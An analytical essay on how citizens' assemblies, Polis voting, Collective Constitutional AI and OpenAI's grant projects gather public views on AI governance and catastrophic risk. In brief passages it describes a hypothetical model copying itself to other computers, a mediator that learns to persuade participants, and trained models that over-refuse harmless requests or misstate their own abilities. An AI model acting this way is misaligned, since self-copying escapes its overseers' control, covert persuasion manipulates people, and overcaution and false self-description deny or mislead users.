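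EPFL helped fund the assembly, hosted it and provided its main lecturer, and the members then recommended lasting funding for research at institutions such as EPFL. EPFL's role may have influenced that recommendation, although survey respondents already trusted universities most before anyone had heard a lecture. In the exit survey, 39 members rated the EPFL team's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11 on average. This is good evidence that nobody openly pushed the members, but people can't easily notice what a lecture leaves out. The members also reported a more favourable view of AI at the end, but without a control group it's unclear how much of that change the assembly caused.

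Snohomish County, in the American state of Washington, gave its assembly a narrower task. According to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*, 40 randomly selected residents spent three weekends considering how their local government should use AI. They discussed bias, accuracy, transparency, the environmental footprint of data centres and how AI could make county services more efficient. They spent more than 1,000 hours in total, about 25 each, and approved 35 of more than 50 proposals. A county can act quickly on such advice, but an assembly with this task would not be expected to address extinction.

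### Which decisions suit an assembly

Assemblies may be better at some parts of AI governance than others. Xiyue (2026) argues in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* that they are very well suited to deciding what a society values and how much risk it should bear for those values. They can also judge afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately, and neither task requires an immediate answer.

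Citizens' assemblies are poorly suited to diagnosing technical incidents. If a model starts copying itself to other computers, someone must work out why within hours, using specialised knowledge and perhaps details that would be dangerous to share. There is also no time to recruit and brief 40 people. But Xiyue suggests that an assembly could set the limits of emergency powers in advance. It could decide, for instance, that officials may shut down a data centre for three days without a court order but may not block news about the incident.

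*Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* is more optimistic about speed because an existing panel can reconvene quickly. It proposes parallel juries for different parts of the problem, including one for safety review. Standing juries would avoid months of recruitment, and their members would learn from each case. They would still need specialists to identify what had gone wrong, so they seem better placed to judge a company's response than to diagnose the fault.

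An assembly seems ideal for deciding how much extinction risk from AI is acceptable, because the question is about values, everyone bears the risk, and members can debate it sensibly without knowing how AI models work. If members decided that no model may have more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing extinction, the limit would allow up to 800,000 expected deaths per model, based on a population of eight billion. Some members might find this outrageous, while others might accept it for a model that would probably cure several diseases.

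The limit alone won't settle whether a company may release a particular model. One evaluator might put its risk at 1 in a million and another at 1 in 200, and the members have no good way to find out who is right. But how cautious to be when experts disagree is a question of values, and without a rule for such cases, whoever picks the evaluator effectively sets the acceptable risk. The assembly could rule that a release has to wait if two of five independent evaluators put the risk above the limit.

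A limit on extinction risk could also make other worst cases more likely. A government that monitors every large computer might prevent a fatal accident, but it would also be closer to a permanent tyranny. So the members need to consider how much of one risk they would accept to reduce the other. Someone who thinks dystopian survival is 60% as bad as extinction, as Ana and Ben did, should accept up to 1.67 extra percentage points of dystopia risk for each point of extinction risk removed (1 ÷ 0.6).

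Xiyue's other task, the review afterwards, would be impossible after extinction because nobody would be left to do it. An assembly could review only near misses and whether companies had kept to the limits. It would also exclude some of those with the most at stake, since a lottery can't select future generations or AI systems that might one day suffer.

### What a joint text can hide

People who disagree about which outcome is worst can easily agree on the wording of a recommendation. If 18 of an assembly's 40 members think extinction is the worst outcome, 14 choose mass suffering and 8 choose dystopian survival, all 40 could still sincerely vote for "Governments must prevent AI from causing an irreversible catastrophe". But that recommendation would not help an official choose between research on preventing extinction and research on whether AI systems can suffer.

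Members have little time for drafting and want a text they can all support, and vaguer wording is often the quickest way to get one. The Swiss members rated their satisfaction with the final report at 10.4 out of 11, and none of them rated it negatively. They could have been this satisfied because they agreed about everything or because the report left out their disagreements. The vote counts might help show which, but the EPFL AI Center doesn't publish them.

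Separate ballots would show where members disagree. Each member could rank the outcomes confidentially before drafting starts and again after the final vote. The organisers would publish the text together with the number of members who chose each ranking. The early ballot is needed because members who have spent a day defending a compromise may find it hard to remember, or admit, what they thought before.

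A minority report would add the reasons, which a ballot leaves out. The 14 members who most fear mass suffering could explain why on their own page, with the number of signatures at the top so that readers don't mistake them for a majority or a lone eccentric. But members who know they can publish their own page may put less effort into persuading the others or finding a real compromise. That risk seems worth taking when the purpose is to find out what people think is worst, and perhaps less so when a government needs one workable plan.

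### AI that drafts the common statement

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind built an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine, which they described in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). Each member of a small group writes down an opinion. A language model drafts several group statements, another model predicts how each member would rank them, and the system picks the draft that does best in a simulated vote. The members criticise this draft, and the system revises it. In experiments with more than 5,000 people in Britain, participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were often less divided afterwards.

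Such a system could let many more people take part in an assembly. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, expects AI to make structured discussion possible among tens of thousands of people, with translation and plain-language explanations for those who need them. In Japan, the party Team Mirai already uses a chatbot that asks citizens about a problem and turns their answers into a policy proposal, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Supercooperation*. If enough people back the proposal, the party's lawmakers may submit it to the national legislature, where Team Mirai won eleven lower-house seats in February 2026.

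The Habermas Machine's main strength, finding the wording with the broadest support, could be a weakness for eliciting worst-case priorities. It will probably select "extinction and tyranny must both be prevented" over "tyranny would be worse". Weinberg warns that summarising tools already make people sound more united than they are and lose unusual views. In Weinberg's example, 200 of 10,000 comments on a transit plan are about its effect on one immigrant neighbourhood, and the summary files them under "community impact". If only a few people worry that AI systems could suffer, their view could be lost under "ethical concerns" in the same way.

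Members may also feel less responsible for a statement they didn't write. Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026), in *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, argue that assemblies train people to reason and disagree with one another, and that "consensus generators" let them skip this work. They report that practitioners describe AI summaries as a "layer of plastic wrap" between people and their own conclusions, and they prefer tools that flag when a group is about to agree without addressing a strong objection. Such a tool would suit a discussion of worst cases much better, since it would delay agreement on vague wording.

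An AI mediator could also persuade participants instead of helping them understand each other, and either could leave a group less divided after reading its draft. In the DeliberationBench experiment, conversations of about ten minutes shifted people's opinions. A mediator that developers train to win approval could learn to persuade without anybody intending it, and its own values might then influence the result. Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* cites a comparison by The Economist of 25 leading models with people in 88 countries, in which the models' values were often more extreme than the average respondent's.

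Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, suggests using several models in dialogue, so that there is at least a record of the positions they took and abandoned, but admits that a few companies would still control them all. Organisers could also test directly for persuasion by randomly assigning groups either a human or an AI mediator and comparing members' confidential rankings before and after. If the groups with AI mediators consistently moved towards one outcome, someone would need to find out which arguments had moved them.

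### Proposals for a global assembly

Some people want a global citizens' assembly on AI, partly because a Swiss assembly, for example, can't decide how much extinction risk the rest of the world should bear. Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) made an early case for choosing ordinary people by lottery to help govern AI in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*. DemocracyNext, the institute that Chwalisz founded, supports assemblies but responded to several proposals for a global one on AI in January 2025 by arguing for local and regional engagement.

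Landemore's plan from August 2026 has three stages, because AI may develop too quickly for a global assembly to come first:

1. AI companies use their chatbots to ask people around the world what they want from AI and what it should never be allowed to do. This produces a draft within months.
2. People discuss the draft with one another online, with AI facilitators, and correct it.
3. Countries hold their own assemblies, with referendums where possible, and a global assembly approves, amends or replaces the text.

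The result would have no legal force, but Landemore hopes it would gain influence over decades, as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights did. The early stages would give a lot of power to the companies whose products are under discussion, and Landemore accepts that the companies' users may not be representative. The question of what AI should never do is at least open-ended, so people could answer "wipe us out" or "torture anyone".

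*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), which Landemore wrote with Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, proposes a global assembly as part of a plan to slow AI down. Landemore and Tang compare the race between companies, and between the US and China, to a "stag hunt", in which everyone does best by cooperating but nobody wants to be the only one who does. Suppose a shared slowdown is worth 5 to each country, racing is worth 3 whatever the other does, and slowing down alone is worth nothing. If a country thinks its rival will slow down with probability *p*, its expected value from slowing down is 5*p*, which exceeds 3 only if *p* is above 60%.

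On this view, countries need assurance more than coercion. Landemore and Tang think assurance requires verification and a witness whom all sides believe. Independent evaluators could verify, but they lose credibility with a rival government if the labs hire them and set the risk limits. An assembly independent of companies and governments could plausibly set limits that no competitor had chosen. It would be less convincing as a witness, since its members couldn't inspect a model themselves. *p* would rise only if both Washington and Beijing trusted the lottery that selected the members.

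No global assembly on AI appears to have met by early December 2026, although the permanent Global Citizens' Assembly could take up the topic. The Iswe Foundation convenes this assembly, which first met on 17 January 2026 to discuss climate and food. *Climate and food from a global perspective* describes a plan for 14 three-hour online sessions, with 105 members (about one for every 78 million people) grouped by time zone. Iswe's chief executive, Rich Wilson, wrote in DeSmog's *As the UN General Assembly Turns 80* (2026) that discussions on AI would follow later in the year, and Global Citizens' Assembly's *Where everyone on Earth can take part* lists AI governance among the issues for its long-term work.

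In July, Iswe and other groups also launched a campaign called the Citizens' Track on AI at a roundtable in Geneva (Connected by Data, 2026). They want international AI talks to include "docking points", where officials would have to consider the results of public deliberation (Davies, *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*). Connected by Data's *Towards a Citizens Track on AI Governance* distinguishes short community conversations, longer community assemblies and formal citizens' assemblies. In September the campaign was holding workshops to design a toolkit for community assemblies. Its next big opportunity is the Geneva AI Summit, scheduled for 21 and 22 June 2027 (BAKOM, *Geneva AI Summit 2027*, 2026).

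## Collective Constitutional AI: from public votes to a trained model

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) asked about 1,000 American adults to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, then trained a language model on the result. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth et al., 2024) describes this model as the first, to the researchers' knowledge, to be trained on principles collected from the public. Unlike the members of a citizens' assembly, the participants never talked to each other or agreed on a text. They voted on short statements one at a time, and the researchers used a formula to choose which statements went into the constitution.

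Votes could shape the model because Anthropic's training method, Constitutional AI, uses written principles. The model produces two responses to a prompt, and a grader model picks the one that better fits a principle such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". The model then learns to give the kind of response that the grader picks. Anthropic's employees had written the standard constitution for Claude, the company's commercial model, drawing on sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The experiment compared this constitution with one from the public.

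### From 1,127 statements to 75 principles

The survey company PureSpectrum recruited 1,002 people to represent American adults by age, gender, income and region, but its tools didn't allow the researchers to balance the sample by race. The researchers also admitted only people who had recently read news about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because many people in the unfiltered pilots had submitted nonsense. A deliberative poll would have briefed the others instead of excluding them. The filter probably left the sample with too many people who had a special interest in AI. The researchers assumed that it wouldn't bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT, but that is a much lower bar than reading about AI and discussing it.

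The participants used a version of Polis, a platform that Taiwan had used to discuss the regulation of Uber and Airbnb (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, *Polis*, 2021). They voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on each statement, and after 30 votes they could add their own statements. The researchers had supplied 21 "seed statements" as examples. They took seven from the standard constitution and wrote others to cover a range of views.

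| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Statements submitted | 1,127 |
| Votes cast | 38,252 |
| Statements left after moderation | 275 |
| Distinct ideas selected | 95 |
| Principles in the public constitution | 75 |

CIP moderated the statements alone and removed about three quarters of them. Many were duplicates, nonsense or insults. Others asked for something a constitution can't deliver, such as an AI that reports illegal activity. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023) acknowledges that reasonable people could disagree with some of these decisions. The focus on a chatbot's behaviour also limited what people could say about worst cases. A demand that companies stop building AI they can't control would presumably have been removed, because a chatbot can't meet it by changing what it says.

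The researchers ranked the remaining statements by group-aware consensus and went down the list until they had 95 different ideas, which put the effective cut-off at a score of 0.723. They chose 95 because the standard constitution contained that many, and they knew that training worked with a document of about that size. If Anthropic's employees had written a longer standard constitution, the public one would have included more of the public's ideas.

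Finally, the researchers merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. For example, three statements about racism and sexism became a single principle. Some people had probably submitted duplicates without seeing the earlier statements, and the researchers didn't want this to give an idea extra weight. Anthropic admits that keeping the duplicates might have represented majority opinion better, and that the team wasn't sure it had made the right choice.

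### How Polis scores a statement

Polis first sorts the participants into opinion groups, using only their votes. It records each "agree" as +1, each "disagree" as −1 and each "pass" as 0, and fills the gaps with the average vote on the statement. It then uses principal component analysis to reduce these numbers to two dimensions, so that people who vote alike are close together on a map. The software tries dividing the map into two to five clusters and keeps the number that separates people best. In Anthropic's experiment, there were two groups.

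For each group, Polis estimates the chance that a random member agrees with a statement:

*P* = (agree votes + 1) / (all votes + 2)

The score for group-aware consensus is the product of these estimates:

score = *P*₁ × *P*₂ × … (one factor for each group)

The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* explains the added 1 and 2. They make the estimate one half when there are no votes, which avoids division by zero. They also prevent a statement from getting a perfect score after a handful of votes. If three people in each of two groups vote and all agree, the score is only 0.64 (4/5 × 4/5).

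Suppose everyone in two groups, one of 900 people and one of 100, votes on two statements. The first statement has 80% support in each group. The second has 95% support in the large group and 40% in the small one.

| | First statement | Second statement |
|---|---|---|
| Large group | 721/902 = 0.799 | 856/902 = 0.949 |
| Small group | 81/102 = 0.794 | 41/102 = 0.402 |
| Score | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| Support among all 1,000 voters | 80% | 89.5% |

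The second statement is more popular, but its score is much lower because 60 people in the small group don't support it. Polis's developers designed the score this way to prevent a "tyranny of the majority", in which a large group gets its way over the objections of a small one.

Both statements would have missed Anthropic's cut-off. A statement with equal support in two groups needs about 85% in each to reach 0.723. The cut-off also can't be applied to other polls, because each additional group multiplies the score by another number below one. A statement with 85% support in each of five groups would score 0.44.

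### What happens to minority and intense views

Suppose the same 1,000 people vote on "An AI should treat endless mass suffering as worse than human extinction". Everyone in the small group agrees and considers it the most important statement on the platform. Half of the large group agrees too. The score is about 0.50 (451/902 × 101/102), so the statement misses the cut-off, as it would even if 70% of the large group agreed. A small group can therefore keep a statement off the list, but needs very broad support from everyone else to get one on.

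This rule seems sensible for a chatbot that all of these people might use, but it's a bad way to find out what they fear most. The opposite statement, that extinction is worse, would probably fail as well, and a reader of the final list wouldn't know the question had come up. Something similar happened in the experiment, where one seed statement put the common good above individual rights and another put individual liberty above collective welfare. Neither had enough support across the groups, so the public constitution leaves the conflict unresolved.

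Polis keeps the information that the selection discards, because its software calculates how much more likely the members of a group are to agree with a statement than everyone else. For the second statement in the table, the large group is about 2.4 times as likely to agree (0.949/0.402). Organisers could publish each group's most distinctive statements next to the consensus list. Huang and colleagues show some of them, but they trained the model only on the consensus. The score can also protect a minority only if the clustering places it in its own group. Fifty people who worry about AI systems suffering but otherwise vote like everyone else would be scattered across both groups, and their objections would barely change either group's estimate.

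Unfamiliar ideas face a further disadvantage. A "pass" counts as a vote, so a statement with 60% agreement and 40% passes gets the same score as one with 60% agreement and 40% opposition. Polis also shows a statement less often when many people pass on it. Under Small and colleagues' formula, a statement that 50% support and 40% pass on has about a sixth of the priority of one that 80% support and 5% pass on, all else equal. A briefing might help people decide about s-risks, but many would pass when they first encountered the idea, and Polis would then show the statement to fewer people.

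The votes don't record how strongly anyone feels. Someone who would accept almost any sacrifice to avoid a permanent dictatorship casts the same "agree" vote as someone who mildly prefers a polite chatbot. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that some principles probably matter more to people than others, but they gave them all equal weight. The principle against eradicating humanity therefore counts no more than those favoring the "more convenient" or the "least scary" response.

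Participants also never had to choose between statements. A person can agree that an AI must not help wipe out humanity and that it must not help torture people, without deciding which would be worse. Small and colleagues recommend another platform, All Our Ideas, where people see two statements and choose the one they prefer. They recommend it for ideas that most people support but would rank differently, a description that fits worst-case priorities well. The team behind the experiment had built a prototype with All Our Ideas but abandoned it just before the launch, and chose Polis partly because both organisations had worked with it before.

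### What the public constitution contains

Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* prints both constitutions in full. About half of their concepts overlap. The public constitution puts more emphasis on objectivity and impartiality, and on making AI accessible to people with disabilities. Its principles more often describe what a model should do than what it should avoid. Some are so general that it's hard to see how a grader would apply them, such as those for choosing the response with "the most good qualities" or the one that is "most worthwhile". Participants didn't have to negotiate a joint text, as they would in a citizens' assembly, but a high cut-off for consensus also favours statements that nobody has a reason to reject.

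Four of the 75 principles come closest to worst cases.

| What the principle asks for | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| The response "less likely to threaten humanity or act to eradicate humanity" | A seed statement based on the standard constitution, merged with a participant's statement |
| The response "least likely to control, rule, or lead humans" | Three statements from participants |
| The response that "least endorses torture, slavery, or cruelty" | A seed statement based on the standard constitution |
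| The response least likely to injure people or let them come to harm | Apparently Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics |

The principle about control is the most interesting of these for dystopian survival. The researchers hadn't suggested it, but several participants proposed it in slightly different words. Another participant wrote that AI "should not wish to eradicate humans". Members of the Swiss citizens' assembly had four days but included nothing so direct in their conclusions. However, the American participants may have seen the seed statement about threats to humanity before writing their own.

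Huang and colleagues doubt that the seed statements made much difference, because only the first few voters were more likely to see them than the other statements. Yet at least nine of the 21 seed statements reappear in the public constitution, either almost unchanged or merged with others, and two of them make up much of its content on worst cases. Participants might have proposed similar principles anyway, and they didn't approve every seed statement. For example, the constitution doesn't include the idea that an AI should obey its user.

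The principle on torture concerns what a chatbot endorses and would apply equally to one victim or a trillion, so it is far from a view about s-risks. None of the 75 principles mentions animals, future generations or AI systems that might suffer. The constitution also doesn't rank extinction against tyranny or torture. Huang and colleagues left all such trade-offs to the model, and they acknowledge that these trade-offs need much more human input.

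Anthropic's employees wrote far more about catastrophe than the public did. Nearly all of the last 15 of the 58 principles in the standard constitution are about threats to humanity or an AI's own goals, power and identity, including one about which response is "less existentially risky for the human race". But the number of principles on a subject doesn't show how much either group worries about it, because the researchers merged repeated ideas in the public constitution and left the repetition in the standard one, where the word "harmless" appears six times.

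### What changed in the model

The researchers trained two models the size of Claude Instant, a smaller model Anthropic offered at the time. They used the same data, settings and number of training steps for both, so any systematic difference should come from the constitutions. Early versions of both were so cautious that they could answer "hey" by apologising for earlier harmful responses. The researchers fixed this by giving less weight to the harmlessness training data. They also used the same prompts for both models, which they later called a likely mistake because some public principles had little to do with those prompts.

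| Test | Public model | Standard model |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and language (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, in Elo points | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harm rating, in Elo points | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

The two models were equally capable. For the last two rows, people chatted with two models at once and chose the response they preferred, and the researchers converted these choices into points on Elo, the rating system used in chess. The difference in helpfulness is well within the margin of error. Huang and colleagues call the harm rating "harmfulness" in one place and "harmlessness" in another, so it's unclear which model did better on it. The 22-point difference in that rating is barely statistically significant, and on the usual Elo scale it means that one model wins about 53% of the comparisons.

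The public model had lower bias scores in all nine categories of BBQ, a test of whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question doesn't contain enough information to answer it. The drop was especially large for disability, which the public's principle on accessibility may explain. Anthropic describes the overall difference as clear but small.

To measure political leaning, the researchers compared the models' answers to opinion polls with those of Americans of different ideologies. Both models were slightly closer to liberals than to conservatives, and the choice of constitution didn't measurably change that. But the public model's answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less similar to those of every political group than the other model's were, so following the public's wishes about behavior can make a model's stated opinions less like the public's. Huang and colleagues think this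 happened because the public model more often declined to give an opinion, which people in a poll rarely do.

Even minor principles can affect individual responses. The public model refused to tell a very scary story about death, which the researchers connect to a principle favoring the least scary response. When asked whether it could learn new things, the public model answered that it was designed to learn continuously, in line with a principle about learning from mistakes. The standard model answered, more accurately, that it couldn't. But the public model explained why the moon landings were real, while the standard model said it had no view.

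The researchers chose many of these prompts to bring out differences, so the examples don't show how often the models differed in ordinary use. They also had no direct way to measure how well a model followed its constitution. None of the standard tests was about extinction, loss of control or mass suffering, so it's unknown whether the principles on those subjects changed the model.

### Whether voting on statements is deliberation

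Anthropic calls the experiment an "online deliberation process", but it didn't meet the standards of a deliberative poll. Participants got instructions and a page of frequently asked questions, but no briefing with arguments for and against each rule. They couldn't question experts or reply to each other. Each person voted on only a fraction of the 275 statements. Nobody voted a second time, so the data can't show whether anyone learned something or changed their mind.

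Huang and colleagues accept much of this. They write that letting participants deliberate, "rather than just contributing individual statements and voting", could produce a more reflective public voice. They also think they should have shown people examples of how a model behaves, because people can agree on a principle and still disagree about what it requires. For instance, two people who both want a chatbot that doesn't threaten humanity might disagree about whether it should help a biologist study a dangerous virus.

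In *Computing consensus*, a study of Polis, the linguistic anthropologist Connor (2026) argues that the platform produces "illusions of consensus". In Connor's view, people form opinions in relation to other people and in particular circumstances, so votes on isolated statements don't add up to a public opinion. Connor quotes Rogier de la Rive Box, the leader of a Dutch civic association that tried Polis once and gave it up. De la Rive Box saw no substantive connection between the statements Polis had identified as consensus, and believes that real consensus requires discussion in person.

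I think the criticism is right about the word "consensus" but too harsh if it implies that the votes are worthless. If 90% of both groups agree that AI should never rule humans, that is worth knowing even if they never discussed it. The lack of replies also has advantages. Small and colleagues report that Polis discourages trolling. Participants also can't defer to a confident speaker, and other people's statements may raise considerations they hadn't thought of.

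Polis can't make people defend their answers. A participant could agree that AI should always respect human autonomy and that it should always prevent harm, without noticing that the two might conflict. Huang and colleagues found that opinions were rarely polarised, and suggest that public participation might transcend partisan divides. They measured polarisation as 1 minus the gap between the share who agree and the share who disagree. The median was 0.25, which is the score for a statement that 85% support and 10% oppose. But few statements made people choose between two good things, and those that did tended to be divisive. The researchers also didn't compare the votes of different demographic groups, so the low polarisation is weak evidence about partisan divides.

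The process is essentially a one-shot survey in which the respondents wrote many of the questions. Letting them write questions makes it easier to find out which worries people raise, but it helps little with questions that are new to most people, such as whether extinction is worse than dystopian survival.

### Public input at Anthropic since 2023

CIP called the experiment a success and hoped that developers would build such processes into their main models. Anthropic did so to a small extent. In March 2024 it reported in its model card for Claude 3 that it had added a principle on respect for disability rights, taken from this research. The two constitutions had differed noticeably on accessibility, so the public had raised something Anthropic's employees had overlooked.

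Anthropic's list of principles made the experiment fairly easy, because a sentence with enough votes could go straight into it. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* that Anthropic replaced the list in January 2026 with a long document explaining the reasons for the behaviour it wants. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) describes this document as a crucial part of training that directly shapes Claude's behaviour. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an essay on the California Law Review's website, puts its length at 79 pages. It would be much harder to turn 38,252 votes into a connected argument of that length.

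The public doesn't appear to have voted on any part of Anthropic's new constitution. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists five people at Anthropic, "several Claude models" and many other contributors as its authors, and acknowledges external reviewers. According to ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude*, the outside experts came from fields such as law, psychology and philosophy. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) notes that the document also contains hard constraints, including a ban on helping with bioweapons. Those constraints cover some of the worst things a model could help bring about, and the company and its advisers chose them.

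Members of the public may also find it hard to comment on the text. The current version of Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* names Claude as the primary audience and puts precision ahead of accessibility. The legal scholar Yuval Shany objects to this choice in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, arguing that if Anthropic thinks the document is inaccessible to the public, it should have written a version that suits them better. Anyone putting the constitution to a citizens' assembly or a deliberative poll would need such a version for the briefing materials.

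Anthropic has instead sought outside views through conversations and a large survey. Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026) describes talks with clergy, philosophers and other thinkers from over 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. The company promises to involve more kinds of people later. Other companies have also turned to religious leaders, according to PBS News' *To make AI morally good, tech companies are turning to religion* (2026). These advisers may have thought more about suffering and the end of the world than almost anyone in a random sample. But they don't represent the public, and a company that picks its own advisers can avoid people it expects to disagree with.

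Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) mentions a survey, far larger than the 2023 experiment, that asked 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries what they wanted from AI. Many hoped for more time for life outside work. Because the respondents already used Claude, the survey left out people who avoid AI because they fear it. Asking people what they want is also more likely to bring out hopes than judgments about which catastrophe would be worst.

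## OpenAI's grants, risk rankings and public survey

OpenAI began collecting public input in 2023, the same year as Anthropic, but it started by paying other people to develop the methods. In May, its nonprofit offered ten grants of $100,000 each for experiments with a democratic process for deciding what rules AI systems should follow. OpenAI was more interested in finding better ways to ask the public than in the participants' answers. According to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), each team had to involve at least 500 participants and make its code public.

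The call also required the rules to stay "within the bounds defined by the law". OpenAI said the results would not bind it "at least for now" and described the programme as a complement to government regulation. It suggested eight questions, such as whether an assistant should give medical advice and who should appear in a picture of "a CEO". All eight were about how models behave, so that a team could change a model as the public recommended and compare it with the original. The question closest to the subject of catastrophe was which kinds of content developers should limit or refuse.

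OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports that nearly 1,000 applications came from 113 countries and that the ten winning teams had members from 12 countries.

### Methods for people who disagree deeply

The votes behind Anthropic's public constitution did not record how strongly people felt or the values behind their opinions. Several of the teams OpenAI funded worked on these problems.

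The Democratic Fine-Tuning team used a chatbot to elicit people's values. The chatbot presented a scenario to each participant and wrote a "value card" describing what the participant thought mattered in that situation. The participant could then review the card. In the team's "moral graph", the cards are points, and arrows between them show which values people judge wiser than others.

Suppose Farah's card is about keeping the future open for later generations, and Goran's is about sparing whoever would suffer most. Far more people share Farah's value, so it would win a vote. But if many of them read Goran's card and think it is the wiser guide for thinking about a future of permanent misery, the arrow points to Goran's. The graph can show that the majority respects a value held by a minority. It helps less if everybody judges their own value to be the wisest, since the arrows then give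 the same result as a vote. A chatbot could also bias the comparison by writing one card more eloquently than the other.

The Collective Dialogues team searched for policies that opposing groups would all support. Participants deliberated on an issue, AI drafted policy clauses, experts selected and edited them, and a final vote followed. All the guidelines from the American sessions, even those on vaccine information, had more than 72% support among Democrats, Republicans and independents alike.

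Support of 72% in each party is impressive for vaccines, where the parties disagree. It's less reassuring for a conflict of values that cuts across parties, because up to 28% of each party could still object on principle. In every session, the team met a small group who felt strongly that restricting an AI assistant's answers was wrong in all cases, and a majority vote overruled them. One of the popular clauses, with 85% support on average, provided for regular updates to the policy as new issues arise, and people with opposite values can easily agree to revisit a question later.

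The Inclusive.AI team let participants spread voting tokens over many statements to show how strongly they felt. In a poll on worst-case outcomes, for example, each person could divide ten tokens among the outcomes they most want to prevent.

| | Tokens from each of 70 people | Tokens from each of 30 people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 5 | 0 | 350 |
| Dystopian survival | 4 | 0 | 280 |
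| Mass suffering | 1 | 10 | 370 |

Mass suffering comes first, although 70 of the 100 people gave more tokens to extinction. OpenAI reports that people found voting methods more democratic and fair when the methods showed how strongly people felt and gave everyone an equal say. But tokens give people a reason to exaggerate. If the 70 expected this result, they could put all their tokens on extinction and win by 700 to 300. Tokens also show only how a person divides their concern. Someone who is deeply worried about all three outcomes has the same ten tokens as someone who hardly cares about any of them.

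Generative Social Choice used mathematical theory to pick out a few key positions, rather than a single answer, that show the range of opinion as well as some common ground. This seems the most promising of the four ideas for worst-case priorities, since a reader would see that some people fear extinction most and others fear endless suffering. But with room for only three positions, a view that 5% of people hold will probably be missing.

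Many of the teams found that public views changed often, even from one day to the next. OpenAI concluded that a process should be thorough enough to capture deeper values that rarely change, and sensitive or frequent enough to detect changes in opinion. Some of the changes may have been sampling noise, because if a team polled a different group of 500 people on each of two days, the results could differ by about six percentage points without anybody changing their mind.

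Recruitment was also difficult. Some teams found that people they recruited online were more optimistic about AI, and that optimists were more enthusiastic about how models behaved. The team from Rappler, a news organisation in the Philippines, had trouble transcribing its discussions because speech recognition worked poorly in languages such as Tagalog and Hiligaynon. A poll on AI risk that relies on speech recognition could miss the views of people who already have the least say.

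### Ranking AI risks two at a time

In June 2023, the Collective Intelligence Project ran a separate exercise in which 1,000 Americans ranked their concerns about AI. The sample matched the population on age, gender, income and region. OpenAI was the exercise's "committed audience", meaning the company promised to consider and respond to the results.

In OpenAI's recorded conversation *The Importance of Public Input in Designing AI Systems* (2023), CIP's founders, Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang, say they asked about risks because they wanted the public to help decide which tests developers should run on their models. Few people could answer a question about how to design such a test, so CIP asked what worried them and worked out which tests would fit those worries.

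Participants chose between pairs of statements on All Our Ideas. Each statement completed the phrase "I want to make sure…" in a sentence about keeping the public safe from AI. The Collective Intelligence Project wrote 92 of the 136 statements, and participants added the other 44. The project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) lists the five highest-scoring and five lowest-scoring statements.

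| Statement, shortened | Score |
|---|---|
| People fully understand AI; overreliance on something they don't understand is a huge concern | 67 |
| There is enough regulation to make AI a positive for society | 66 |
| AI has controls for checking facts and detecting hate speech and planned violence | 64 |
| AI helps people and doesn't hurt them | 64 |
| Nobody uses AI for subversive purposes, and its developers are transparent | 63 |
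| People don't get too attached to chatbots as partners or friends | 37 |
| The model "does just repeat" what the user will agree with | 37 |
| AI models are dangerous and need regulation like nuclear weapons | 35 |
| AI models are free to speak as they wish, as people are | 33 |
| Get rid of regulations and let AI run wild | 20 |

Participants had written all of the top five statements, so letting people add their own was clearly worthwhile. CIP concluded that people want regulation and that they care more about good governance than about any specific risk. The contrast between 66 for enough regulation and 20 for none supports the first conclusion. The second is less certain, because "enough regulation" appeals to anyone who has any worry about AI, whereas a statement about one risk appeals mainly to people who worry about that risk.

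The exact wording mattered a lot. The comparison with nuclear weapons came third from last, even though it is also a call for regulation. The statement about a model that "does just repeat" what users agree with may be missing a "not", in which case nobody can tell what its low score means. The winning statement makes two points, and CIP used it to argue that developers should test for overreliance. But the category of statements about AI's impact on thinking skills came only twelfth of 15, so many voters may have chosen the winner for its first point. A discussion between six participants and OpenAI, in which overreliance was a prominent worry, is better evidence for CIP's reading. One participant feared that governments would rely on AI for every decision because it was better at making them, and that people would "lose control over our life".

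CIP published no rank for any statement about extinction. The closest category is "Advanced AI", whose ten statements include ones about AI taking over or developing a survival instinct. It came sixth of 15, behind oversight, understanding, governance, misuse and performance, and third among the 11 categories that describe a type of risk. On average, Americans ranked its statements above those about bias, job losses and damage to mental health. Voters never saw a demand that humankind stop "dabbling in AI AT ALL", because CIP removed statements that developers couldn't act on.

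### From pairwise votes to a ranking

All Our Ideas ranks the statements by how often they win and lose. A score of 67, read as a percentage, means a statement won about two-thirds of its comparisons. Participants don't have to rank all 136 statements, and they can't call everything important, as they could if they rated each risk separately.

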